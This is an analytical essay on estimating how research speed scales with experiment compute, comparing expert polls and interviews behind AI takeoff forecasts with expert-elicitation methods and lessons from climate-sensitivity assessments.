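The slopes for exam scores and task length concern training compute. For experiment compute, a forecaster needs to know how much faster or slower researchers would find improvements if they had more or less of it. Nearly all the published answers come from researchers imagining compute budgets they have never had, and the exponents implied by those answers differ severalfold.

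### Two polls and an adjustment

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) used two informal polls for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. One question was how much faster the respondent's own research would progress with ten times as much compute, and the other was how much slower with a tenth as much.

On Twitter, 185 people answered the first question by choosing a band. About 26 percent expected to go less than 20 percent faster, 37 percent expected to go more than twice as fast, and the rest fell in between. The median speedup is therefore between 1.2 and 2 times, which gives an exponent between 0.08 and 0.30. If the answers in the middle band were spread evenly, the median would be about 1.7 times and the exponent about 0.23.

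Six AI safety researchers answered both questions on Slack. For ten times the compute, their answers ranged from 1.01 to more than 1.5 times the current speed, with a median of 1.18. For a tenth of the compute, they ranged from 0.2 to 1, with a median of 0.6. These medians correspond to exponents of 0.07 for the increase and 0.22 for the cut.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the polls as better than nothing, and both Slack medians are fragile. The median of 1.18 is roughly halfway between one person's answer of 1.1 and another's of 1.25. The forecast lists only five replies about the compute cut. One put theoretical work at full speed and empirical work at half speed, and Kokotajlo and Lifland counted it as two answers. Counting only the empirical answer would have given a median of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.30, while counting only the theoretical one would have given a median of about 0.7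 and an exponent of 0.15.

They then lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 for researchers at the leading AI companies, which raises the exponent from 0.22 to 0.40. They reasoned that the safety researchers' work seemed to need less compute than the work of the people on Twitter, which may in turn need less than work at the frontier. The Twitter poll supports the direction of this change, since its exponent for an increase in compute is about three times the Slack one, but the size of the change is a guess. Tripling the Slack exponent for a cut in compute would give about 0.67 and leave researchers with roughly a fifth of their speed. By that estimate 0.4 understates the slowdown, although a ratio between two rough medians is weak support for any particular number.

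### Why the losses look larger than the gains

If the same exponent held in both directions, a group that keeps 60 percent of its speed with a tenth of the compute would go 1.67 times as fast with ten times the compute, but the Slack researchers expected it to go 1.18 times as fast.

Part of this gap could be a real change in returns. Researchers need time to write code and think about results, and extra chips are of little use while they do it. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if a company's best team got all of the company's compute instead of a fifth of it, the team would go about 1.5 times as fast, an exponent of 0.25. Its chips would stand idle or do unimportant work while people wrote the next experiment. They think the same team could go about five times as fast, an exponent of 1, if AI systems wrote the code almost at once. On this view, the exponent falls as compute becomes more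 plentiful relative to labour.

A CES function can reproduce both Slack medians. If C is compute and v is research speed, each relative to today, then

$$v = \left[\,s\,C^{-p} + (1-s)\,\right]^{-1/p}$$

Here s is the exponent for small changes around today's budget, and p sets how poorly labour and compute replace each other. With s = 0.12 and p = 0.57, ten times the compute gives about 1.18 times today's speed, and a tenth of the compute gives about 0.6 times. But the curve levels off at about 1.25, so no amount of compute could make these researchers more than a quarter faster. That limit is hard to believe, and one of the six had already given a figure above 1.5 for a tenfold increase.

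The way people answer such questions could also produce a gap. A researcher asked about a cut is likely to think of current projects, many of which would become impossible overnight. If asked about an increase, the same researcher has to think of new projects worth ten times the compute, which is harder to do in the time it takes to answer a poll. With a year to adapt, people would find projects that need less compute after a cut and more ambitious ones after an increase, and both changes would narrow the gap.

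Giving answers in percentages adds a smaller distortion. Someone who expects to work "30 percent faster" with ten times the compute and "30 percent slower" with a tenth may think the two answers match, but they imply exponents of 0.11 and 0.15. This explains only a little of the difference between 0.07 and 0.22.

The returns to compute probably do flatten somewhat, because idle chips are a familiar problem and nobody expects unlimited compute to bring unlimited speed. Six people's answers on Slack aren't enough to show how much of the gap this flattening explains. Anyone using the polls therefore has to decide whether an increase or a cut in today's compute is the relevant case. For a forecast of what a larger data centre would do for research, the relevant answer is the one about ten times the compute. AI 2027 used the answer about a cut, although its scenario doesn't include one.

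### Stretching the answer to a thirtyfold cut

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI researchers eventually work 30 times as fast as people. If the chips that run their experiments also became 30 times as fast, research as a whole would go 30 times faster. But the chips stay as they are, so an hour's worth of thinking comes with only a thirtieth of the compute it used to have. The speed-up is therefore 30 multiplied by the share of their speed that researchers would keep after a thirtyfold cut in compute. With a constant exponent a, this comes to

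$$30 \times 30^{-a} = 30^{\,1-a}$$

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that researchers would keep about 22 percent of their speed, which gives a speed-up of 6.6, rounded to 7. But the formula in their footnote raises 0.4 to the power log 30 / log 10, or 1.48, which gives 26 percent and a speed-up of about 7.7.

This slip matters much less than the earlier adjustment. With the unadjusted Slack median of 0.6, the same calculation gives a speed-up of 14. The 22 percent may even be more accurate than the 26 percent. If the curve passes through 0.4 at a tenth of the compute and bends as sharply as the two Slack medians suggest, research at a thirtieth of the compute would run at about 20 percent of its original speed.

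AI systems don't sleep, so one could argue that they would be 60 or 100 times as fast as people. One forecaster, Lifland, would have raised the sevenfold figure to about 10 for this reason. The other, Kokotajlo, kept it at 7, partly because round-the-clock work is worth less than faster thinking and partly because the poll had asked only about a tenfold cut.

### Greenblatt's fivefold cut

Greenblatt has considered a smaller cut, in an argument about export controls on chips. He would expect algorithmic progress to go about half as fast if the number and quality of human researchers stayed the same and their compute fell to a fifth. Taken literally, that is an exponent of 0.43. His working formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, which is the special case of a CES function in which each input keeps the same exponent at every level:

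$$\text{research speed} \propto (\text{speed of labour})^{0.5} \times (\text{compute})^{0.5}$$

A fivefold cut in compute then slows research by a factor of 2.2. He also infers a compute exponent of 0.43 from the AI 2027 numbers, which gives a factor of 2.0.

The two figures agree well, but the second adds little independent evidence. With an exponent of 0.43, a 30-fold speed-up of researchers gives a sevenfold speed-up of research, since 30 to the power 0.57 (1 − 0.43) is 7. The sevenfold estimate came from a few Slack answers, an adjustment for frontier researchers and a rounded extrapolation.

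Once AI systems do all the research, Greenblatt expects the same fivefold cut in compute to slow progress by a factor of about 3.5. The cut would then reduce the number of AI researchers as well as the number of experiments. He assumes that extra parallel researchers are worth much less than faster ones, so he gives their number an exponent of only 0.25. Adding the 0.5 for experiments gives 0.75, which implies a slowdown by a factor of 3.3. He rounded this up because less compute might also reduce the speed or quality of the AI researchers, and because he expects experiment compute to matter more when labour is cheap. A shortage of outside data would make the slowdown smaller, but he doubts this would matter much.

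| Source | Change in compute | Research speed | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack poll | × 10 | × 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Twitter poll | × 10 | × 1.2 to 2 | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, one team | × 5 | × 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Slack poll | ÷ 10 | × 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, frontier | ÷ 10 | × 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, extrapolated | ÷ 30 | × 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Greenblatt, human researchers | ÷ 5 | × 0.5 | 0.43 |
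| Greenblatt, automated research | ÷ 5 | × 0.29 | 0.78 |

The last row describes a different response from the others, because the cut removes workers as well as experiments. Anyone who uses 0.78 as the exponent for experiment compute and then adjusts separately for the lost workers would count that loss twice.

In the rows for human researchers, every exponent of 0.4 or more comes from a question about less compute. If the same exponents applied to increases, ten times the compute would make research 2.5 times as fast with an exponent of 0.40 and 3.2 times as fast with 0.5. Only 37 percent of the Twitter respondents expected their speed to at least double. Greenblatt meant his estimate for changes around current budgets, so it may not hold for a tenfold increase, but a forecaster who treats the exponent as constant assumes that it does.

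### Thirty copies of every researcher

Interviewers can also ask experts to imagine abundant labour while compute grows as usual. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined replacing each person at their company with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on additional chips.

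Each researcher first reconsidered a past project of at least a month and estimated how long it would have taken in this scenario. The interviewer then turned to the whole field and asked how quickly it would make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years. Dividing the usual time by the new time gives these speed-ups:

| Researcher | Own project | 3 years of progress | 10 years of progress | Another period |
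|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 2 to 2.5 | × 3 (30 years) |
| 2 | × 2 to 10 | | | × 3.3 (5 years) |
| 3 | × 8 to 11, perhaps far more | | | × 20 (60 years) |
| 4 | × 10 | × 10 | × 2.5 to 3.3 | |
| 5 | | × 3 | × 5 to 10 | |

Forethought summarises the overall pace as 2 to 20 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the range as 1.5 to 20, evidently because they include the first researcher's three-year answer, and put the average on a logarithmic scale at about 5. (The speed-ups that the researchers gave for separate causes multiply to a good deal more.)

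The range reflects both disagreement between researchers and differences in the periods they considered. The estimate of 20 was for 60 years of progress, and the estimate of 1.5 was for three years. Three researchers answered for ten years, with estimates from 2 to 10. The estimates don't change consistently with the length of the period. Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speed-ups over longer periods, while researcher 4's estimate fell from 10 times to about 3.

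Researcher 4's pattern can be explained by growth in computing power. Ten years of normal progress includes ten years of that growth. Making the same progress in three years means doing without seven years of it and making up the difference with better software. So an answer about overall progress mixes the effects of training compute and experiment compute.

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to isolate software progress by doubling the interview average from 5 to 10, on the grounds that about half of recent progress came from training compute. The doubled figure can be roughly compared with the polls. In the poll-based estimate, making everyone 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of software progress by 7, and having 30 copies of everyone multiplies it by another 3, for a total of 21. The interview figure for nearly the same scenario is 10. If the extra copies still contribute a factor of 3,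 the factor from speed has to fall from 7 to 3.3 to match the interviews, and the compute exponent has to rise from 0.43 to about 0.65. The people with experience at leading companies thus seem to regard compute as a tighter limit than the adjusted poll suggests. This inference depends on the doubling and the factor of 3, which are both guesses.

The researchers' reasons are more useful than the average. Most said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queuing for compute, so more labour wouldn't speed up progress enormously. Another expected diminishing returns from algorithms without more compute, once the readily available advances were used up. A third thought progress would speed up, because a new approach as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) would probably arrive within three to ten years, and abundant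 labour would help people explore it.

These views reflect a disagreement about how much more researchers could learn from the same number of experiments. One researcher thought that competent people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, so AI researchers might gain a lot by picking more of the best ones.

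They also differed over how far small experiments can replace large ones. Small experiments use little compute and are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, so cheap labour would allow many more of them. But some methods work only at scale. Training on human ratings, for example, may not improve a model as small as GPT-2 even though it improves GPT-3. If many important ideas work only at scale, the compute exponent will stay high however much labour there is.

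The interview script probably pushed the estimates up. Whenever a researcher named a limit, the interviewer asked how abundant labour might get around it. The interviewer later read out a list of possible efficiency gains, but the script had no matching list of further obstacles. The questions about overall pace came after the first round of prompts about getting around limits, but before the list.

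### What conference authors thought about the past decade

The largest samples come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning conferences since 2016. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 researchers responded, 17 percent of those contacted. Each received a random subset of the questions, so fewer than 738 answered any given question about inputs to AI progress. In these questions, respondents estimated how much less AI capabilities would have advanced over a past decade with less of some input. The hardware question instead covered an unspecified number of years, in which prices fell by a factor of 5 rather than 20.

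| Change in the past | Median loss of progress | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 25% | 0.42 |
| Half the funding | 35% | 0.62 |
| Half the effort on training datasets | 50% | 1.0 |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | (not a resource) |
| Hardware 5 times cheaper instead of 20 | 60% | 0.7 to 1.3 |

The exponents use total progress over the period as a measure of average speed. The hardware exponent is a range because the price gap opens gradually. By the end of the period, the same money buys a quarter as much computing, which gives an exponent of 0.7 if only the final level matters. The logarithmic average over the whole period is half as much computing, which gives 1.3.

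None of these is an exponent for experiment compute, because cheaper hardware also allows larger training runs and the outcome is progress in capability from every cause. The funding question offers an indirect estimate. Money buys researchers, computing and data. If these inputs multiply, their exponents should add up to the exponent for funding. Subtracting the 0.42 for researchers from the 0.62 for funding leaves about 0.2 for everything else. That is close to the Slack and Twitter polls but a small fraction of what the hardware question implies. Respondents to the same survey therefore treated compute as a minor input when they thought about budgets and as the most important one when they thought about chip prices.

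The larger answers are also hard to reconcile. If each input added its own share of progress, halving all of them would halve progress, so the separate losses should add up to 50 percent. The median losses for hardware, datasets and algorithms alone add up to 160 percent. These answers make more sense if a shortage of any one input holds back the others, although even then a loss of 60 percent is too large. Many people may also have heard "half as much" and answered "half".

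*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the questions in a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. Hardware prices again had the largest estimated effect, and researcher effort and algorithms had the smallest. Grace and colleagues noted many more answers of exactly 0 percent and 100 percent than they had expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. They also argued that the fairly similar effects across inputs count against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. If many answers came from misunderstandings, they would make the estimated effects more similar whatever people believed, so the similarity isn't strong evidence against that view.

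The answer about researchers is the most useful of the five because we can check the forecasters' estimates against it. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.25 for the number of parallel researchers implies that halving their number would slow progress by 16 percent, and the factor of 3 for 30 copies in AI 2027 implies 20 percent. The conference authors' median of 25 percent is a little higher than both.

### What each group could have seen

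The Slack respondents know their own work well, but most of it seems to need little compute. Anyone could vote in the Twitter poll, so its 185 respondents may have had anything from a student's single graphics card to a share of a company's data centre. Both polls asked about the respondent's own research, but the forecast is about the pace of a whole company.

Grace and colleagues surveyed published researchers, but the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years. About half were therefore judging a decade in which they had worked in their area for at most five years. They also had little time to work out their answers, since AI Impacts asked for current best guesses and estimated that the whole 2022 questionnaire would take about 15 minutes.

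The five interviewees had the best view of how a leading company uses its compute. Forethought found them through professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect relatively fast progress, which makes it more notable that most of them named experiments as the main limit. But they had never seen their company run with a tenth of its compute, or ten times as much, while its staff stayed the same. Someone in their position can see one team receive more chips while the other teams carry on as before. That team can use code and ideas from the rest of the company. A company whose compute all grows at once has no similar outside source, so its exponent could be lower than the one its staff have observed.

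## How should an expert be asked for an exponent?

In the Slack poll behind AI 2027, the same six people gave answers that implied an exponent of 0.07 when asked about more compute and 0.22 when asked about less. Part of that gap may come from how the questions prompted them to think. Since the 1960s, statisticians have worked on more careful ways to turn a person's judgement into numbers with stated uncertainty, a process called elicitation. Much of their work supports asking about a quantity like a scaling exponent indirectly. The expert is asked for an outcome she can picture, such as how fast her team would work with half its compute, and the exponent is calculated from her answer.

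### Why outcomes are easier to judge than exponents

*Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes questions about a model's parameters from questions about its observables, which someone could measure directly. A question about a parameter works if the expert has an intuitive sense of what the number means and how large it usually is. An astronomer can estimate a star's weight, for example, because the star has a weight whatever statistical model one uses. Many other parameters have a meaning only within a model.

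Experts can usually give more useful answers about research speed at a given level of compute than about the exponent itself. If research speed doesn't follow a power law in compute, no single exponent is correct, and a researcher who answers "0.4" tells the forecaster very little. If she says that half the compute would leave her at three quarters of her current speed, she can be right whatever the shape of the curve. The forecaster can then try fitting a power law, a log-linear response or a CES function to her answers. *Adaptive Forecasting Models Based on Predictive Distributions* (Winkler, Smith and Kulkarni, 1978) similarly favours asking experts about the variable to be forecast, because models and their parameters are hard to think about intuitively and the forecaster can fit various models afterwards. But someone who fits loss curves for a living probably knows the loss exponent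 by heart, so a forecaster can ask for it directly.

Kadane, Dickey and colleagues developed a method of this kind in 1980 for linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of several inputs. The statistician chooses particular values of the inputs and asks the expert for fractiles of the outcome, such as the value it has a 50 percent chance of exceeding, then the value it has a 25 percent chance of exceeding. As *Re-examining informative prior elicitation* describes, these answers lead back to a probability distribution for the weights themselves. Statisticians call this predictive elicitation. The same approach suits a scaling exponent because a power law becomes a straight line when both quantities are put on logarithmic scales:

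$$\log Y = \log k + a \log R$$

The exponent a is the slope of the line, so two answers are enough to calculate it:

$$a = \frac{\log Y_2 - \log Y_1}{\log R_2 - \log R_1}$$

A third answer tests whether the line is straight.

An expert's range for an outcome can combine her uncertainty about the slope with her expectation that luck will make some projects go faster than others. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* warns that experts who reflect on their own experience may report how much cases vary instead of how unsure they are about the average. A researcher whose projects would keep anywhere from 30 to 100 percent of their speed might still be fairly confident that the average is near 75 percent. The question should therefore be about the average over many projects.

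Predictive elicitation becomes laborious when a model has many inputs. Mikkola and colleagues note that the 1980 method can handle at least four inputs, but hundreds would require far too many questions. Models of AI research usually have only two or three, such as compute and labour, but an expert's views of them may be related. Someone who thinks chips are the main limit probably also thinks extra staff would help less. If a forecaster collects the two exponents separately and treats them as independent, the model will include combinations that no expert believes. A simple check is to ask experts what would happen if compute and staff both halved.

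Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005) define a successful elicitation as one that faithfully represents the expert's opinion, whether or not that opinion is true. A better question can therefore clarify what the expert thinks, but it can't give her knowledge she doesn't have. There is also little direct evidence that the extra effort is worthwhile in practice. Mikkola and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown the value of such methods in a prominent application, partly because trials require experts to work with unfamiliar tools for a long time. The case for asking about outcomes rests mostly on a good argument and long experience in a few fields.

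### A procedure in six steps

1. Fix the terms of the question: the resource, the outcome, the range, the time allowed for adjustment, and everything that stays constant.
2. Ask for a low value and a high value, challenge both, and ask for the middle value last.
3. Ask separately about half the resource, twice the resource, a tenth of it and ten times as much.
4. Convert every answer into an exponent and compare the exponents.
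5. Show the expert any contradictions and let her revise her answers or explain them.
6. Fit a probability distribution, and show her what it implies.

The first step deserves the most time. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter on practice in climate research, reports that differences in how experts interpret a question have sometimes mattered at least as much as the technique used to elicit their probabilities. For experiment compute, a usable question might be: "Starting next month, your team has half its current compute for experiments, not counting the company's main training runs. Staff, AI tools and access to published research stay the same. After six months to adapt, how much progress would you make per month, on average, compared with now?" If the question left out the six months, one expert might assume that projects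 would be abandoned, and another that they would be redesigned to use fewer chips.

"Progress per month" is still vague. An interviewer could ask instead how long the team would take to find a method that cuts training cost by 20 percent, or how long a finished project would have taken with half the compute. Forethought asked its interviewees the second kind of question. Time is easier to picture than speed, but the interviewer has to invert the answer to get a speed. For example, a project that takes a third longer is running at 75 percent of its original speed.

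Interviewers ask for the extremes first because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. In the 2014 talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan gives the example of a colleague who often drives to the airport. The colleague first says the drive takes at most 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and he raises his maximum to 65. Morgan then asks for the minimum, then the chances of particular times, and finally the best estimate. The colleague puts a 65 percent chance on more than 40 minutes, so his original maximum was close to what he now considers an ordinary drive.

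The interviewer can ask an expert on compute how halving the compute might halve her team's speed, or how it might barely affect it. If she can explain a result outside her range, she should consider widening the range. The Climate Change Science Program's chapter also notes that some experts find it easier to give a value with a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded than an absolute maximum, and that some widen their ranges a lot when reminded to include surprises. The interviewer has to use the same form of question for everyone. If one researcher's range covers 90 percent of her probability and another's covers all of it, the forecaster can't tell from the widths who is less certain.

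The third step asks about more resources as well as fewer, because the exponent may depend on the size or direction of the change. The size of the change also affects how far an error in the answer, such as rounding, shifts the estimated exponent. If the true exponent is about 0.4, an error of five percentage points shifts the estimate by about 0.10 when the question is about half the compute, but by only 0.06 when it is about a tenth. People are more likely to have experienced something like a halving, though, so it helps to ask both questions.

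Mikkola and colleagues recommend asking for more answers than the calculation needs for another reason. People's answers are imprecise, so a compromise between several is likely to represent their knowledge better than an exact fit to a few. A least-squares fit can settle contradictions between answers, as can treating each answer as a noisy report of an underlying belief. It is better to ask the expert about the contradictions first, since she may have a reason that neither method would find.

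### An invented example

Suppose a researcher says that halving her team's experiment compute would leave it at 0.75 of its current speed, with a range from 0.6 to 0.9. The exponent is minus the base-2 logarithm of each answer, which gives 0.42 for the middle value and a range from 0.15 to 0.74. The ends swap places, because keeping more speed means a lower exponent. If the exponent stays constant, her answer has consequences for the other questions:

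| Change in compute | Speed if a = 0.15 | Speed if a = 0.42 | Speed if a = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ÷ 10 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| ÷ 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| × 2 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| × 10 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

A tenfold cut should therefore leave her team at about 0.38 of its current speed. But when the interviewer asks about one, she says 0.6. That implies an exponent of 0.22, which would leave the team at 0.86 of its speed after a halving, not 0.75.

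Her two best guesses conflict, but 0.6 is inside the range of 0.18 to 0.70 that follows from her first answer, so she already considered an exponent of 0.22 possible. The interviewer can first check that she imagined the same situation both times. She may have pictured a sudden halving but a tenfold cut with a year's warning. In that case, both answers may be right, and the interviewer should repeat one question.

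If the situations match, the interviewer can take her through the cut one halving at a time. At 0.75 per halving, half the compute leaves 0.75 of the speed, a quarter leaves 0.56, an eighth leaves 0.42 and a tenth leaves 0.38. She can say where this stops sounding right. She may find 0.56 too low already and decide that she was too pessimistic about the first halving, or she may accept each step, see that the losses multiply faster than she had thought, and lower her 0.6. If she also expects twice the compute to give 1.3 times her speed, which implies an exponent of 0.38, that gives her original 0.75 some support.

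She may also keep both answers for a good reason. If half her progress comes from theory that needs no chips, and the other half is proportional to compute, her speed is

$$v = 0.5 + 0.5\,C$$

where C is compute relative to today. Half the compute then leaves 0.75 of her speed, and a tenth leaves 0.55, which is close to her 0.6. A single power law doesn't describe her research, and the interviewer has learned more than an exponent could have told him. But this formula also implies that she would work at half speed with no experiment compute at all. He should ask whether she believes that.

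The choice matters most when a forecaster extrapolates beyond the range of the questions. For a thirtyfold cut, an exponent of 0.42 leaves 24% of current speed, an exponent of 0.22 leaves 47%, and the formula with half theory leaves 52%. Averaging the two exponents to 0.32 would hide the disagreement. If the interview ends before the expert can resolve it, the forecaster can use a least-squares fit to the logarithms of her two answers, which gives an exponent of 0.24. This is closer to 0.22 than to 0.42 because the tenfold cut covers more than three times as much of the logarithmic scale as the other cut.

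Suppose she lowers her second answer to 0.4, which is close enough to 0.38 to keep the original exponent. If her range was meant to cover 90 percent of her probability, a normal distribution with a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.18 fits reasonably well. It gives about a 1 percent chance that the exponent is below zero, which would mean that less compute makes research faster. The forecaster can cut off that part of the distribution. The distribution also implies a 50 percent chance that halving compute would leave her at 0.69 to 0.82 of her speed, and a 50 percent chance that a tenfold cut would leave her at 0.29 to 0.51. She never stated these numbers, so she should see them before anyone uses them.

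### Several experts

Morgan advises choosing people who represent all the main views in a field instead of a random sample, because the aim is to learn what well-informed people think and why, and a lone dissenter may be right. For compute exponents, that means including people who run large experiments, people who work mostly on theory and people who manage compute budgets.

Three common procedures let experts learn from one another without simply following the most confident person. Delphi, the oldest, uses several rounds of written answers in which participants explain their estimates, read those of the others with their explanations, and revise their own. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts give private judgements, discuss them with a facilitator, and agree on a single distribution that represents what an impartial observer could reasonably believe after hearing them.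 The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) also includes a discussion, but each expert then gives a second estimate in private and the organiser combines the results.

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | private | private | private |
| Exchange of reasons | in writing, usually anonymous | facilitated discussion | facilitated discussion of anonymous estimates |
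| Final estimate | each expert revises over several rounds | the group agrees on one distribution | each expert revises once, privately |
| Combined by | organiser, often with a median | the experts themselves | organiser, usually with an average |

For scaling exponents, IDEA seems the best starting point. The discussion would reveal different assumptions about adjustment time or main training runs, and the private second estimates would show how much disagreement remained. SHELF is more suitable when someone needs a single distribution for a decision, but its consensus could hide that one expert believes the exponent is 0.1 and another believes it is 0.7. Delphi is easier to run across several companies, but according to the Climate Change Science Program's chapter, it usually allows less technical depth than long individual interviews.

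Group discussion can make experts more consistent but less certain, as *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* found in a study of risks to bays in New Zealand. The greater uncertainty may well be an improvement, since experts often give ranges that are too narrow.

More elaborate group methods exist, but they take a lot of work. In one procedure for assessing earthquake risk, a panel of experts evaluates competing views and advises on how to represent the position of the field as a whole. Invited advocates may defend these views in debate with the panel. The process can take each expert weeks or more. Nobody has put comparable effort into estimating the exponent for experiment compute.

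### Averaging exponents is not averaging multipliers

Two experts who agree on every definition may still give exponents of 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging their exponents gives 0.4. Averaging the speeds they predict gives a different answer, and the difference grows with the range:

| Change in compute | Speed if a = 0.1 | Speed if a = 0.7 | Speed at average exponent | Average speed | Exponent implied by average speed |
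|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ÷ 10 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| × 2 | 1.07 | 1.62 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 0.43 |
| × 10 | 1.26 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.50 |
| × 1,000 | 2.0 | 126 | 16 | 64 | 0.60 |

Averaging exponents is the same as taking the geometric mean of the multipliers, so it treats gains and losses symmetrically. A plain average of multipliers favours the expert who predicts the larger multiplier, which is the one with the high exponent when compute increases and the one with the low exponent when compute is cut. This can make gains and losses appear to differ even though both experts believe the exponent is constant. This difference is in the opposite direction from the gap in the Slack poll, so it can't explain that gap.

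The right average depends on its purpose. If a forecaster thinks the experts are equally likely to be correct and wants the expected speed with ten times the compute, the answer is 3.1. If she wants one typical exponent to describe the group, 0.4 is more sensible. A median avoids most of the problem, because with an odd number of experts the middle expert is the same on either scale, but it doesn't show how much the experts disagree.

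It is safest to run the forecast separately for each expert. Morgan warns strongly against combining experts' distributions when they will go into a non-linear model, such as the AI 2027 formula for the speed-up of research, $30^{1-a}$, where $a$ is the exponent. If one expert estimates an exponent of 0.1 and another estimates 0.7, the formula gives speed-ups of 21-fold and 2.8-fold. Averaging the exponents first gives 7.7-fold, which matches neither expert's estimate.

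Morgan's rule is somewhat stricter than the mathematics requires. A forecaster could draw half her simulations from each of two experts' distributions, and each simulation would be consistent with one expert's view. But if the experts disagree about how research works, combining the results into a single distribution will still hide the disagreement that readers most need to see. Some researchers would instead give more weight to experts who do well on seed questions.

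### What climate scientists learned by asking about a doubling

Climate science has the longest record of asking experts for a number similar to a scaling exponent. That number is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Warming is log-linear in carbon dioxide, because each doubling adds roughly the same number of degrees.

To define how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide causes, climate scientists had to specify how long the climate has to adjust. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines equilibrium climate sensitivity as the warming after the climate has settled, and transient climate response as the warming at the moment of doubling if carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year, which takes 70 years. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gives a likely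 range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C for the transient response, according to *High-resolution (1 km) Köppen-Geiger maps for 1901–2099*, while a 2020 assessment gives a 66 percent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C for long-run sensitivity. Two experts who answered "How much warming does a doubling cause?" with 1.8 and 3.2 °C might not disagree, because the first could mean the transient response and the second the long-run warming.

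Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed climate scientists for a study published in 1995. They asked each expert for a probability distribution of the change in global average temperature 200 years after a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. This question specifies both which input changes and how long the climate has to adjust. They also asked how the experts' uncertainty might change after further research. When Morgan elicits judgements, he often has experts sort cards naming the factors that affect the answer, once by how strongly each factor matters and once by how much it adds to their uncertainty. He usually brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can mention results the expert seems to have overlooked. Sometimes the expert has forgotten them, but more often the expert knows the work and has reasons to discount it.

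All but one of the experts gave broadly similar distributions for climate sensitivity. Their answers varied far more for a closely related quantity, the difference in temperature between the poles and the equator. They may have agreed on sensitivity partly because it was a famous number with a well-known range and they had all read the same papers. AI forecasters should expect something similar for widely discussed quantities, such as the growth of METR's time horizon. Asking experts about related but less familiar quantities would show whether a consensus rests on a shared understanding of the mechanism.

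Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face. They presented three paths of radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, and asked for the resulting temperatures. This is close to predictive elicitation, because the experts judged an outcome that someone will eventually measure. Even for a moderate increase in forcing, the experts' median estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C. Some pairs of experts gave distributions whose middle halves didn't overlap. The experts agreed that clouds were the main source of their uncertainty.

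The study also asked about long-run sensitivity. *Call Off the Quest* (2007) reports that the IPCC had concluded in 2007 that this was likely between 2 and 4.5 °C, with a 1 in 3 chance that it was outside that range. If the chance is the same on both sides, the probability that it is above 4.5 °C is about 17 percent. Zickfeld and colleagues found that 10 of the 14 experts gave a higher probability than that. The individual interviews thus revealed more concern about extreme warming than the consensus statement expressed.

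Later evidence supports giving less weight to very high sensitivity than most of the experts did in 2010. The 2020 assessment's range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C puts about 17 percent of the probability above 3.9 °C, so less than 17 percent is above 4.5 °C. This doesn't prove the experts wrong, because nobody has observed the true value and the 2020 figure uses a slightly different definition of sensitivity.

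Most of them also expected that 20 years of research would reduce their own uncertainty only modestly. The 66 percent range in published assessments isn't the same as an individual's uncertainty, but its width shrank from 2.5 to 1.3 °C in 13 years. Researchers narrowed it by combining several kinds of evidence, including temperatures during the last ice age, which count strongly against sensitivities above 4.5 °C. Climate models haven't converged. According to *network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity*, the newest generation has a wider spread than the previous one.

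The high end was hard to rule out partly because of how feedbacks add up. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* argues that better knowledge of the underlying processes does little to reduce the probability of large warming. In the usual simplified formula, a doubling of CO2 causes warming of about 1.2 °C divided by (1 − f), where f is the combined strength of the feedbacks. Values of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 for f give 2.4, 3.4 and 6.0 °C. Equal steps in f produce increasingly large steps in warming, so an expert who gives a modest, symmetrical range for f has in effect predicted a long tail of extreme warming, perhaps without noticing. The same thing happens when a forecaster applies an expert's symmetrical range for an exponent to a thousandfold increase in compute.

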